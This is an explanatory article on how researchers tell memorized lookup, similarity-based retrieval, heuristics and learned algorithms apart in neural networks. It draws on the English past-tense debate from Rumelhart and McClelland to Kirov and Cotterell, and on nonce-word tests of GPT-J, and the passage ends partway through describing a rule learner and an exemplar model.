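# How to tell memorized lookup from learned algorithms in neural networks

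## What lookup, similarity, heuristics and algorithms each predict

Neural networks can reach correct answers in several ways, and the answers alone often do not show which one a network used. A network that adds two numbers correctly may have stored the sum or may compute it. Unlike a stored answer, which covers only one question, a general procedure also covers new ones. Psychologists argued about this in the 1980s, when a small network learned to form English past tenses, and researchers now have the same argument about large language models.

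A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value. During training, a program feeds in many examples, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers then test the network on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as longer numbers, are called "out of distribution".

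A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word, a number or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of components. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately.

### Four ways to get 95

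*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account of what happens inside its model Claude, uses the sum 36 + 59 as an example. At least four mechanisms could produce the answer.

Lookup means producing an answer stored for that exact input. For example, the network's weights link "36 + 59" to "95" because that line occurred in the training text, and the network answers without doing any arithmetic. The link doesn't help with 36 + 58, and it may not even help with 59 + 36.

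Retrieval by similarity, which psychologists also call exemplar-based or analogical generalization, answers a new input using stored examples that resemble it. Suppose the training data lacked 36 + 59 but held its four closest neighbours: 35 + 59 = 94, 37 + 59 = 96, 36 + 58 = 94 and 36 + 60 = 96. Copying the answer from any one neighbour would be off by one, but averaging all four gives exactly 95. A method that never adds the two numbers in the question can therefore still score perfectly inside a well-covered range. The method fails outside that range. If the largest stored example is 99 + 99 = 198, it gives something near 198 for 250 + 340 instead of 590.

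Heuristics are partial rules that each apply to some inputs and narrow down the answer without determining it. For 36 + 59, one rule is that a number in the middle thirties plus a number just under sixty is in the nineties. Another is that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 satisfies both. Anthropic found that Claude splits up addition in roughly this way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found single neurons in other language models that act as partial rules, such as one that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180.

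An algorithm is a procedure whose steps give the right answer for every input in a stated domain, whether or not the input occurred in training. To add 36 and 59, the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, giving 95. Repeating the same step for each column adds numbers of any length.

Whether a set of partial rules amounts to an algorithm depends on the stated domain, meaning the inputs the rules are expected to handle. If the size estimate always landed in the right range of ten, the two heuristics above would together give the correct sum of any two two-digit numbers, and so would be an algorithm for two-digit addition.

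The psychology paper *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) draws more general distinctions, based on how a new item is matched to stored knowledge. Take the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". A new animal either meets the condition or fails it, and the rule ignores size and colour. A similarity process compares the animal in full detail with remembered animals, and the match can be partial. If the match must be strict and the stored items are as detailed as the new one, the process is lookup, which Hahn and Chater call a memory bank, and it cannot generalize at all. Heuristics and algorithms are both rules, but they differ in the range of inputs they cover.

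A network can use more than one of the four. The school method of addition includes a small lookup table of single-digit sums, and a network could also store common sums and compute the rest. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted tests from psychology to networks and found that standard networks generalized by exemplar, that is, by similarity to known examples. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) describes transformers trained on some combinations of features and tested on a withheld one, for which a rule about the first feature and overall similarity to the known items predict different responses. The transformers' responses fitted the rule when the relevant information was in the weights but, unless earlier training had required rules, fitted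 similarity when it was in the input text. A finding about one task or one source of information therefore does not necessarily apply to everything else a network does.

### How large a complete table would be

Lookup alone can't explain how a network adds long numbers, because the table would be too large. There are 10^n numbers of n digits, counting leading zeros, so a complete addition table has 10^(2n) entries. That is 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers, 10^10 for five digits, 10^12 for six and 10^20 for ten. Llama3-8B, one of the language models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, has about 8 billion weights, fewer than the five-digit table has entries. Leaving out reversed pairs only halves the table. A network could compress the table much further by exploiting the regularities of addition, but it would then be computing answers from those regularities rather than looking them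 up.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person in a room who cannot add but is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add up, along with a book of instructions. Book A lists the answer to every possible question, which takes 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. If it were cut to 10^20 entries, the probability that it contained a randomly chosen question would be only 10^-180. Book B is about the size of a pamphlet and contains a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns. Levesque concludes that anyone who can really do the task must be taking the numbers apart and combining partial results, and that doing this is addition.

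Levesque's variations on Book B show that adding differs from looking up in whether a procedure can combine the table's entries to handle other inputs, not in the size of the table. A reader who uses a 100 × 100 table to handle two digits at a time is still adding, in base 100. On Levesque's view, a person who is asked only for sums of two ten-digit numbers, and has a device that returns any such sum in one step, does not add at all. The same device becomes part of an addition procedure when the task is to add a list of twenty numbers.

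The argument assumes that the network answers correctly across the whole domain and that the questions are drawn at random, but these conditions often don't hold. Networks make mistakes, and one that is right most of the time could be using similarity or heuristics, both of which need far less storage than a complete table. Test questions often come from published sets, which the training text may contain (researchers call this contamination), and then a small table is enough to do well. So all four explanations remain possible for two-digit sums, while only similarity, heuristics and algorithms remain plausible for long, freshly drawn ones.

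### Plus and quus

Correct answers, however many, do not settle that question by themselves. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now meets 68 + 57. The answer 125 seems obvious. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person may all along have meant "quus":

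x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

On that reading the right answer is 5, and every sum the person has ever done fits both functions equally well.

The same problem can arise when testing a neural network. Suppose a researcher trains a network on 3,000 of the 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and holds out the other 249. Plus and quus agree on every pair, so a perfect held-out score is compatible with either. Testing all numbers up to 1,000 would rule out this quus, but not a version that departs from addition at 1,001. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that even a language model's success on out-of-distribution questions adds only finitely many cases and does not establish that it learned the rule.

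One reply is that a network has a disposition, a fixed tendency to respond in certain ways, which extends to questions nobody has asked it. Barman and colleagues answer that the sceptic can still ask how anyone knows it is a tendency to add and not to "quadd". Kripke himself proposed that an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues doubt that this helps with models, because a model is tested only against a fixed record of past judgments, and because the practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't show what capacity produces them.

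The reply from dispositions still works better for networks than for people in one respect. Kripke asked what a person meant, but an engineer can be content to ask what a network will output, which its weights determine (random sampling aside). Anyone can test 68 + 57, but there are too many inputs to test them all. Looking inside the network helps because quus needs a part that plus does not, one that detects when a number has reached 57 and switches the output to 5. Failing to find such a part is evidence that no list of correct answers could supply, though it doesn't prove the part is absent.

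Hahn and Chater set the paradox aside because it threatens all of cognitive science and so poses no special difficulty for the debate about rules and similarity. That seems right for choosing among the four explanations, but the narrower warning still holds that testing inputs on which the rival explanations agree does little to distinguish them.

### Describing a rule and being driven by one

The meaning of "rule" is in dispute. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without any knowledge of those laws, whereas a motorist who knows the traffic regulations may stop at a red light because of them. Hahn and Chater use both examples, and their companion paper, *Understanding "Rules"* (1998), adds a driver who doesn't know the regulations and stops because the red light is a pretty colour. This driver's behaviour fits the rule, but the rule doesn't cause it.

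People can easily mistake a rule that describes a regularity for one that operates inside the speaker or network. A device that treats each new verb like the most similar-sounding known verb can reproduce much of the regularity of English past tenses without containing a rule. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) goes further, treating rules in general as models of consistencies in behaviour, and holds that the behaviour comes first. If that is so for every rule, anyone searching for a rule inside the network is looking for the wrong kind of thing.

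Hahn and Chater keep the causal notion but require a stored statement of the rule to take part in producing the behaviour. A procedure that is merely built in does not qualify. By that standard, the usual kind of network follows no rules. It also computes no similarity, because activity flows through the weights without the input being compared with anything. Similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, but this also happens in physical systems that compute no similarity, such as rocks splashing into water.

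Taken strictly, this requirement would settle the question about networks without anyone examining one. Researchers who study the inside of networks usually apply a weaker one. They test whether the intermediate results of a procedure, such as the carried 1, exist in the network, and whether changing one of them changes the answer in the way the procedure requires. A network can pass this test without containing any statement of the rule. Because the test is causal, it still separates an algorithm that produces the answers from one that merely describes them.

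### The predictions side by side

Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour on ordinary items. Hahn and Chater discuss a rule for sorting imaginary animals, in which an animal with at least two of the features long legs, angular body and spots is a "builder". An explicit rule, comparison with a typical builder and a one-layer network all give this result, but they differ in other ways, for instance in how they learn and how noise affects them. The table therefore lists six kinds of evidence and what each explanation, in its pure form, predicts for them.

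| Evidence | Lookup | Retrieval by similarity | Heuristics | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items of a familiar kind | No better than guessing | Right where close stored examples point to the right answer | Right where enough partial rules overlap | Right as often as on old items |
| Longer inputs | Failure at once | Answers that stay close to those of the nearest shorter examples | Failure where the rules' ranges end, though parts such as the last digit may survive | Right, or a gradual decline as the steps add up |
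| Rare items | Accuracy depends on how often that exact item occurred in training | Accuracy depends on how many close neighbours the item has | Accuracy depends on whether the rules cover the item's pattern | Rarity makes no difference |
| Error patterns | Gaps at single items, with no system | A neighbour's answer, or a blend of several | One property right and another wrong, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59 | The same slip wherever a faulty step applies, such as a missing carry |
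| Internal structure | Parts that respond to single items | Responses that weaken with distance from stored examples | Separate parts that each respond to a pattern and favour a set of answers | Intermediate results that later steps use |
| Selective damage | Loss of single items | Loss of a whole neighbourhood of similar items | Lower accuracy on the inputs that the damaged rule covers | Failure on every input that needs the damaged step, old or new |

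These predictions are weaker guides than they look in a table. Almost everything a similarity account predicts depends on how similarity is measured. For example, 36 + 59 is close to 37 + 59 if the measure is the size of the numbers, but close to 86 + 19 if it is their last digits. A researcher who assumes the wrong measure may rule out one version of the explanation without testing the true one. Heuristics have the same problem, since different sets of them lead to different predictions.

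The tests are also better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. In one type of experiment, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When they then see a shape larger than any in training, they press for longer than ever before. Copying the nearest remembered response could not produce this, and Hahn and Chater count it as strong evidence against similarity. But it does not show that people learned a rule, because a network with one input and one linear output does the same. Equal accuracy on old and new items is ambiguous too. A rule contains no record of which items came up before, so it should be equally accurate on both, but a memory that stores items in an abstract enough form may be as well.

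Errors can reveal more about whether someone is using a rule or remembered examples. Hahn and Chater suggest a case where people learn the rule "not red, or a triangle" and later misremember it as "not red, and a triangle". These people should make mistakes across the whole set of objects. Someone who relies on remembered examples and misremembers one should make mistakes only on objects that resemble it. In 1998, Hahn and Chater knew of nobody who had tried this.

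They concluded that no single test decides between rules and similarity, though several that point the same way can be persuasive. Tenenbaum, a psychologist, argued in 1999 that the two are special cases of Bayesian learning, which weighs hypotheses by their probability, but granted that the distinction may stay useful for describing how a system carries out that learning. Heuristics make the choice harder still, because a network with enough of them matches the algorithm column on every ordinary item. Researchers then need unusual inputs or evidence from inside the network to distinguish heuristics from an algorithm.

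## Learning the English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 are irregular, such as "go/went" and "sing/sang". Nothing in the sound of "go" predicts "went", so a learner has to memorize some forms, but it must also produce past tenses for new verbs. Researchers have argued since 1986 about whether one mechanism can do both.

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children generalize. Her wug test uses nonce words, which are invented for the experiment. A child sees a picture of one "wug", then a picture of two, and says "wugs". A child who hears that a man knows how to "rick" tends to say that yesterday he "ricked". Lookup can't explain this, because the child has never heard "ricked".

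Children also say "comed" and "goed", often after months of saying "came" and "went", and only later return to the correct forms. Their accuracy on irregular verbs follows a U-shaped curve over time. Many linguists explained both the nonce words and the errors by proposing that the child had acquired an unconscious rule, "add -ed", and at first applied it too widely.

### A network with one layer of weights

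In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) set out to produce the same behaviour without a rule. They compared their idea to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms when balls of wax press against each other, with no description of the pattern anywhere in the process.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network had a fixed number of inputs, so they needed a way to encode words of different lengths. They described each word by its overlapping triples of sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Came" has three sounds, k, A (the long vowel) and m. With # marking the edge of the word, its triples are #kA, kAm and Am#. With 35 sounds there are more than 42,000 possible triples, and a network with one unit for each would need about two billion connections. So they broke each triple into triples of phonetic features ("Wickelfeatures"),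 such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", which fits both "came" and "tap". They kept 460 of these. Their encoder also switched on some Wickelfeatures that nearly matched the word, so that what the network learned about one sequence of sounds would carry over to similar ones.

The network had 460 input units for the verb's base form and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input was connected to every output, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. Each output unit added up the weights from the inputs that were on, and then switched on with probability

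p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is that sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. During training, a program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program added 1 to the weights from all active inputs and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program did the reverse. Nothing told the network which verbs were regular.

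The active output features rarely matched a word exactly. A separate decoding network, which did no learning, scored possible words by how many of the active features each could account for.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs to show why such a network can learn both a rule and an exception to it. Each input pattern had one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The correct output kept the first two and swapped 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 became 2-4-8. A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated pairs, yet it learned all 18 pairs that follow the rule, because they share weights. They then made 1-4-7 an exception that stayed 1-4-7. Trained on the exception and one regular pair, the network usually got both right. When training expanded to all 18 pairs, the 17 regular ones shifted the weights toward the rule, and the network began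 to get the exception wrong. After 500 passes through the full set, it got nearly everything right.

### What the 1986 network got right and wrong

Rumelhart and McClelland took 506 verbs and first trained their network on the ten most frequent, including "come", "get", "go" and "look". Eight of the ten are irregular. After ten passes through these, they added 410 verbs of medium frequency and made 190 passes through all 420. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% between the tenth pass and the eleventh.

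Performance on the frequent irregular verbs fell at that point. From about pass 11 to pass 30, regularized forms such as "gived" had a higher combined score than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs. The network also matched children in some finer details. For example, it tended to leave verbs that end in t or d unchanged, as preschool children do.

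The remaining 86 verbs, 72 regular and 14 irregular, tested generalization. The network produced more than 90% of the correct features for these unseen verbs, and almost 85% for the irregular ones alone, where guessing would give 50%. Whole words are a harder test. Counting every candidate word that scored above a threshold of 0.2, the network's answers for the regular verbs were as follows:

| Response to the 72 unseen regular verbs | Verbs |
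|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| No form above the threshold | 6 |

The network regularized most of the 14 unseen irregular verbs, producing forms such as "catched" and "digged". Its answers included the correct form for three of the 14: "bid", "wept" and "clung". "Wept" and "clung" can't have come from lookup, since the network had never been trained on "weep" or "cling". It had been trained on the similar pairs "keep/kept", "sleep/slept" and "swing/swung".

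Rumelhart and McClelland thought it was not quite right to describe their network as either one large rule or a set of rote associations. Every verb changes the same weights during training, so similar verbs reinforce each other, and the network gives a new verb the ending most strongly associated with its sounds. Of the four explanations in the previous section, retrieval by similarity comes closest, although the network keeps no separate record of any example.

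### Pinker and Prince's objections

In their reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince (1988) praised the model for making precise predictions but argued that it failed as an account of how people know a language.

Several objections concern the code. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both contain the same sound triples: #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the network can't distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although they differ only in the order of two neighbouring sounds.

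The code also makes strange patterns easy to learn. No known language forms the past tense by reversing the verb, turning "brag" into "garb", but this network can learn reversal as easily as copying. Copying requires strong weights from each triple ABC to the output ABC, and reversal requires equally strong weights from ABC to CBA. A theory of human language should explain why children never have to learn reversal, and this one does not.

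The errors were also unlike those of adults. Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 unseen regular verbs as failures, including the 12 where a correct form had a wrong competitor. The network produced "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "typeded" for "typed". It gave no clear answer for "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" and "glare". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the young children in Berko's study produced the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such tasks underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who can always form the past tense of "soak".

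Pinker and Prince also noticed that the failures clustered among similar-sounding verbs, such as "jump" and "pump", "soak" and "smoke", and "trail" and "mail". They found it hard to reconstruct the exact causes, but a system that depends on neighbours would be expected to fail this way. They traced the problem to the lack of a variable, a symbol that can stand for any verb stem whatever its sounds. The rule "add -ed to the stem" works for a verb with unfamiliar sounds because it never refers to the sounds, whereas the network had only links from particular sounds to particular endings. Without a variable, they argued, the network could never fully learn reduplication, in which a language copies a whole stem, whatever it is (roughly as in "boom-boom").

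The U-shaped curve, the result that had impressed people most, depended on the training schedule. The dip began when Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 mostly regular verbs at once. They admitted that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but argued that young children's vocabulary does grow explosively at some point. According to Kirov and Cotterell, Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and that children's early vocabulary isn't skewed towards irregular verbs.

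Even with a realistic schedule, a U-shaped curve would not show that rules are absent. Pinker and Prince sketched a simple learner that stores candidate rules and strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it. "Speak/spoke" creates a narrow rule that fits "speak" well, while verbs such as "walk/walked" strengthen a broad rule that fits "speak" less well. Each candidate's score is its fit times its strength. In their example, "spoke" at first scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Once the broad rule reaches a strength of 4, "speaked" scores 0.8 and the learner produces it instead. This learner uses only rules, yet it gets a verb right and later gets it wrong. The dip therefore indicates competition between patterns, which can occur in systems with or without rules.

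### Rules for "walked", memory for "went"

In Pinker and Prince's alternative, later known as the words-and-rules theory, regular past tenses come from a rule, Past = stem + d. The d becomes a t after "walk" and gains a vowel after "pat" because of general facts about English pronunciation. Irregular past tenses come from memory. In their words, "the irregular forms are roughly where grammar leaves off and memory begins". A stored form blocks the rule, which is why adults say "went" and not "goed".

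The theory explains why regular and irregular verbs differ. Memory is better for things that are frequent or that resemble each other, and irregular verbs tend to be frequent (the ten most common English verbs are all irregular) or to come in families such as "blow, grow, throw, know". Regular verbs don't need to be frequent or similar to each other. Pinker and Prince observe that "walked" is no better an example of a past tense than "genuflected".

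They also point to verbs made from nouns. A baseball player who hit a caught fly ball "flied out", not "flew out", and an army "ringed" a city, not "rang" it. These verbs sound the same as the ordinary verbs "fly" and "ring", so a system that works from sound alone should produce the irregular forms. On their account, irregular forms are stored with verb roots in memory, and a verb that comes from a noun has no such root, so the regular rule applies.

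The memory part of the theory must include retrieval by similarity, not just lookup, because irregular patterns occasionally spread to new verbs and pure lookup can't produce that. Some researchers have cited patients whose brain damage affects one kind of verb more than the other as support for the theory, though others dispute that evidence.

### Should "ploamph" be harder than "plip"?

In *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (1993), Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker proposed using unusual verbs to test whether regular past tenses come from a rule and irregular ones from similarity to known verbs. An invented verb such as "spling" sounds like "cling" and "string", so people may be tempted to say "splung". If irregular forms depend on similarity, that temptation should weaken as the invented verb gets less like any real irregular verb. If the regular ending comes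 from a rule that applies to any stem, people should add it to "ploamph", which sounds like no English verb, as readily as to "plip", which rhymes with "slip" and "trip". If the regular ending also depends on similarity, "ploamphed" should come less easily than "plipped". The comparison has to allow for the oddness of the verb itself, because people may dislike "ploamphed" only because they dislike "ploamph".

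Prasada and Pinker concluded that people apply the regular ending like a rule, in the same way whatever the verb sounds like. They also found that the 1986 network failed to give regular endings to invented verbs. In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes disputed the conclusion about people. They asked speakers for the past tenses of invented verbs that all sounded like plausible English, some of which resembled groups of reliably regular verbs. Speakers responded differently to these than to the others, so the regular ending, like the irregular ones, seemed to depend on which existing verbs the new verb sounds like.

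However, Albright and Hayes did not conclude that people lack rules. Their computer model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, contains many explicit rules, some broad and some narrow, each with a confidence score based on how often it works. An invented verb such as "gleed" fits both "add -ed after t or d" and the narrower pattern of "lead/led" and "breed/bred". The model gives a regular ending a higher score when a very reliable narrow rule covers the verb than when only a broad rule does. A response that varies with similarity is therefore evidence against a single general rule, but not against a collection of partial rules, which the previous section called heuristics.

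### A newer network learns nearly all the verbs

Thirty years after the original debate, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried again with an encoder-decoder network, which engineers had developed for machine translation. One part reads the verb sound by sound, and a second writes the past tense sound by sound, looking back at the input as it goes. The network needs no triples and can handle words of any length.

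They used 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 were irregular. They trained on a random 80% of them, used 10% for checks during development and kept 10% for the final test. The network's accuracy differed sharply between the two kinds of verb:

| | Verbs in training | Held-out test verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Irregular | 97.6% | 28.6% |

The network did almost as well on new regular verbs as on familiar ones, which rules out lookup for them. It got most irregular verbs right only if it had seen them, as expected if it had memorized them. The only kind of mistake it made on irregular verbs was adding "-ed", as in "throwed". A person who had never heard "threw" would probably do the same, so the low score on unseen irregular verbs is not a fault.

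The few unseen irregular verbs that the network got right are consistent with it relying on similarity to verbs it had seen. Kirov and Cotterell list five. "Retold", "partook" and "withdrew" are prefixed versions of verbs in the training set, so these held-out verbs weren't entirely new. "Slung" is like "flung" and "clung", and "forsook" is like "took". A random tenth of 168 verbs is only about 17, so the 28.6% depends on a handful of words.

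Kirov and Cotterell compare these results with about 67% for the 1986 network, which is Pinker and Prince's strict count of 48 regular verbs out of 72. They also say the 1986 study had no held-out data, although Rumelhart and McClelland kept 86 verbs out of training. The improvement on unseen regular verbs is large even by the lenient count, which is 60 out of 72 for the old network. However, the newer network was trained on far more verbs, so the improvement can't all be due to its design.

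Getting real verbs right does not show that a network generalizes as people do, so Kirov and Cotterell also tested their network on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs. For "rife", for example, they compared the share of people who said "rifed" or "rofe" with the probability the network gave each form. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the network put the forms in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 on regular forms and 0.45 on irregular ones, slightly better than Albright and Hayes's rule-based model, which scored 0.35 and 0.36.

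### Twenty runs, twenty patterns of generalization

Those correlations came from a single trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same design 20 times from different random starting weights to check whether the starting point mattered. Every run learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the answers for invented verbs varied between runs. The researchers then pooled the answers from 50 runs, treating each run as one participant, and also tried stopping the training early.

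| Model | Rank correlation with people, regular forms | Rank correlation with people, irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and Hayes's rule-based model | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Kirov and Cotterell's single network | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Corkery and colleagues, range over 20 runs | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Corkery and colleagues, 50 runs pooled | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Corkery and colleagues, training stopped after 10 passes | 0.47 | 0.50 |

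Although the last row looks best, after ten passes the networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, unlike any adult speaker. Corkery and colleagues saw a conflict between matching people on real verbs and on invented ones. When they added a second type of correlation and people's ratings of the forms, the older rule-based model fitted the human data best on six of the eight measures.

Part of the instability may come from the measure. The networks usually gave more than 98% of the probability to one answer, so tiny differences in the rest could reorder the verbs. But a different measure, based on each network's top five answers for each verb, was also unstable. The most likely past tense of an invented verb was usually the same across runs, but the second most likely varied.

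The 20 networks gave nearly the same answers to all the verbs in training but differed on new ones, which is a practical version of the problem of plus and quus. A claim about what a type of network learns needs many runs, because one run may show only what that network learned.

### When the default is not the majority

Another weakness of English as a test is that its regular ending is both the default, which speakers use when nothing else applies, and by far the most common. A network that only extends the most common pattern will look as if it had learned a default rule.

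In German plurals, the default ending may not be the most common one. Nouns take one of several endings, and none covers a majority. Many linguists regard -s as the default even though few nouns take it, because speakers use it for names and many borrowed words. For example, the plural of "Mann" (man) is "Männer", but the family of the novelist Thomas Mann are "die Manns". If people treat a rare ending as the default, frequency alone can't make it the default. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez tested encoder-decoder networks on this harder case in *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020), and the networks' answers correlated poorly with those of German speakers.

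*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) shows directly how much frequency can matter. It examines Spanish verbs like "poner" (to put), whose stem is "pon-" in most of the present tense but "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and in all the subjunctive forms, such as "ponga". Neither sound nor meaning explains why "pongo" shares its stem with the subjunctive. The researchers trained five types of transformer on sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the verbs had this irregular pattern, and tested them on verbs absent from training.

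When 90% of the verbs were irregular, the networks got 88–90% of the irregular verbs' forms right but only 24–29% of the regular verbs'. They did badly on whichever class was rare, even the regular one. The English results could have the same cause, since about 96% of the verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's data were regular.

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues then compared the networks with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs. In the most realistic condition, with 10% irregular verbs, 43–49% of the networks' stems fitted the pattern on average, compared with 33% of people's. But people extended the special stem most often to the "I" form (37%) and less often to the subjunctive (27–29%), whereas the three networks that had done best on real verbs extended it to the subjunctive 79–88% of the time and to the "I" form almost never (0–4%). These three had apparently learned "use this stem in the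 subjunctive", a simpler pattern that covers most of the same forms. The other two networks showed no preference. The invented verbs used consonant changes that don't occur in Spanish, so unfamiliar sounds may explain some of the difference between networks and people.

Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as an unseen verb. A network may be tested on "walked" after training on "walks" and "walking", and Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy dropped sharply once no form of a test verb appeared in training. Two studies of the Japanese past tense, *When Irregularity Helps* (2026) and *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), each include a model tested in this stricter way. One irregular type among the second study's 3,958 verbs has only one member, so no network can learn that type as a pattern. A network can only memorize the verb if it is in the training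 set, or guess its past tense if it is in the test set.

### Which objections survived a better network

Pinker and Prince believed many of the 1986 model's failures were inherent in networks of its kind. Later work lets us sort their objections by what each depended on.

Some of Pinker and Prince's objections depended on the sound triples. An encoder-decoder network reads sounds in order, so it gives "albal" and "albalbal" different codes and represents "slit" and "silt" as the same sounds in a different order. Blends such as "membled" also largely disappeared. Pinker and Prince had also objected that a network trained only on past tenses could not use the fact that "walked" and "walks" follow the same pronunciation rule. Kirov and Cotterell trained one network on four verb forms at once, with a tag for each, and it learned faster than the network trained on the past tense alone.

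Other results depended on the input the researchers chose. "Write" and "right" sound the same but have the past tenses "wrote" and "righted", so no system that receives only sounds can get both right, whether it uses rules or weights. The U-shaped curve depended on the training schedule, and the overall dip did not appear when Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data constant. Their network did waver on individual verbs, as children do, switching between "clinged" and "clung" several times before settling on one.

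In response to the objection about reversal, Kirov and Cotterell concede that an encoder-decoder network could probably learn patterns found in no language, though some might take longer than others. Any sufficiently flexible learner has this problem, including one that uses rules, so the objection counts against networks as theories of how children learn language more than against the idea that a network can learn a rule.

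Of the objections, only the missing variable could apply to every network. An accuracy of 98.9% on held-out verbs shows that a network can do without an explicit variable when the new verbs sound like the old ones, but it doesn't show what happens with verbs that sound like nothing in training. Albright and Hayes chose their invented verbs to sound ordinary, so those verbs can't settle the question either. Corkery and colleagues suggest a stricter test with verbs such as "to out-Gorbachev", an example from Prasada and Pinker.

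Corkery and colleagues also looked inside their networks and found that the sounds fell into three groups, matching the three pronunciations of -ed in "walked", "jogged" and "patted". A rule for the regular ending would need this distinction. They did not alter the groups to see whether the endings changed, so the networks may form the groups without using them. Kirov and Cotterell said they could not tell whether regular and irregular verbs took separate paths through their own network.

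## Invented words and models whose training text is known

The small networks in the previous section learned from lists of verbs that researchers had chosen. A large language model learns from billions of words, so researchers have to search that text to be sure an invented word is new to the model, but most developers don't publish it. GPT-J, a 2021 language model with about 6 billion weights, is an exception because its developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of text.

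Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, checked that their nonce words never occur in the Pile, GPT-J's training text. They also trained two much simpler models on words from the Pile, one that works by rules and one that works by similarity to stored examples. If GPT-J's answers for the nonce words agree better with one simple model's answers than with the other's, that is some evidence that GPT-J generalizes in a similar way to that model.

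### "-ity" or "-ness"

The method needs a pattern for which rules and similarity give different answers, so very regular grammar, such as the agreement between subjects and verbs, doesn't work. Hofmann and colleagues chose the endings -ity and -ness, which turn English adjectives into nouns, as in "available/availability" and "selfish/selfishness". Some kinds of adjective nearly always take the same ending, but others vary, such as those in -ive ("sensitivity" but "effectiveness") and -ous ("curiosity" but "nervousness").

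| Adjectives ending in | Different -ity nouns in the Pile | Different -ness nouns in the Pile | Nonce example |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | tegornable |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | friquish |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | cormasive |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | momogorous |

The researchers invented 50 adjectives of each kind. They gave GPT-J each adjective after a short instruction, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and counted whichever of the two possible nouns it gave the higher probability as its choice. Because the wording of an instruction can change a language model's answers, they repeated this with 12 wordings and averaged the results.

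### A rule learner and an exemplar model

The rule-based model is the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Albright and Hayes had used for the past tense. It compares pairs of known words, keeps the sounds they share, and merges the results into increasingly broad rules. A rule counts as less reliable if few words match it. For a new adjective, the model applies only the most reliable rule that fits.

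The exemplar model is the Generalized Context Model, which comes from psychological research on how people sort what they perceive into categories. It stores every adjective with its noun and forms no rules. For a new adjective it calculates

support for -ness = the sum of the new adjective's similarity to each stored adjective that takes -ness

and does the same for -ity. The ending with more support wins, so a few very similar adjectives can outweigh many that are less similar. This is retrieval by similarity.

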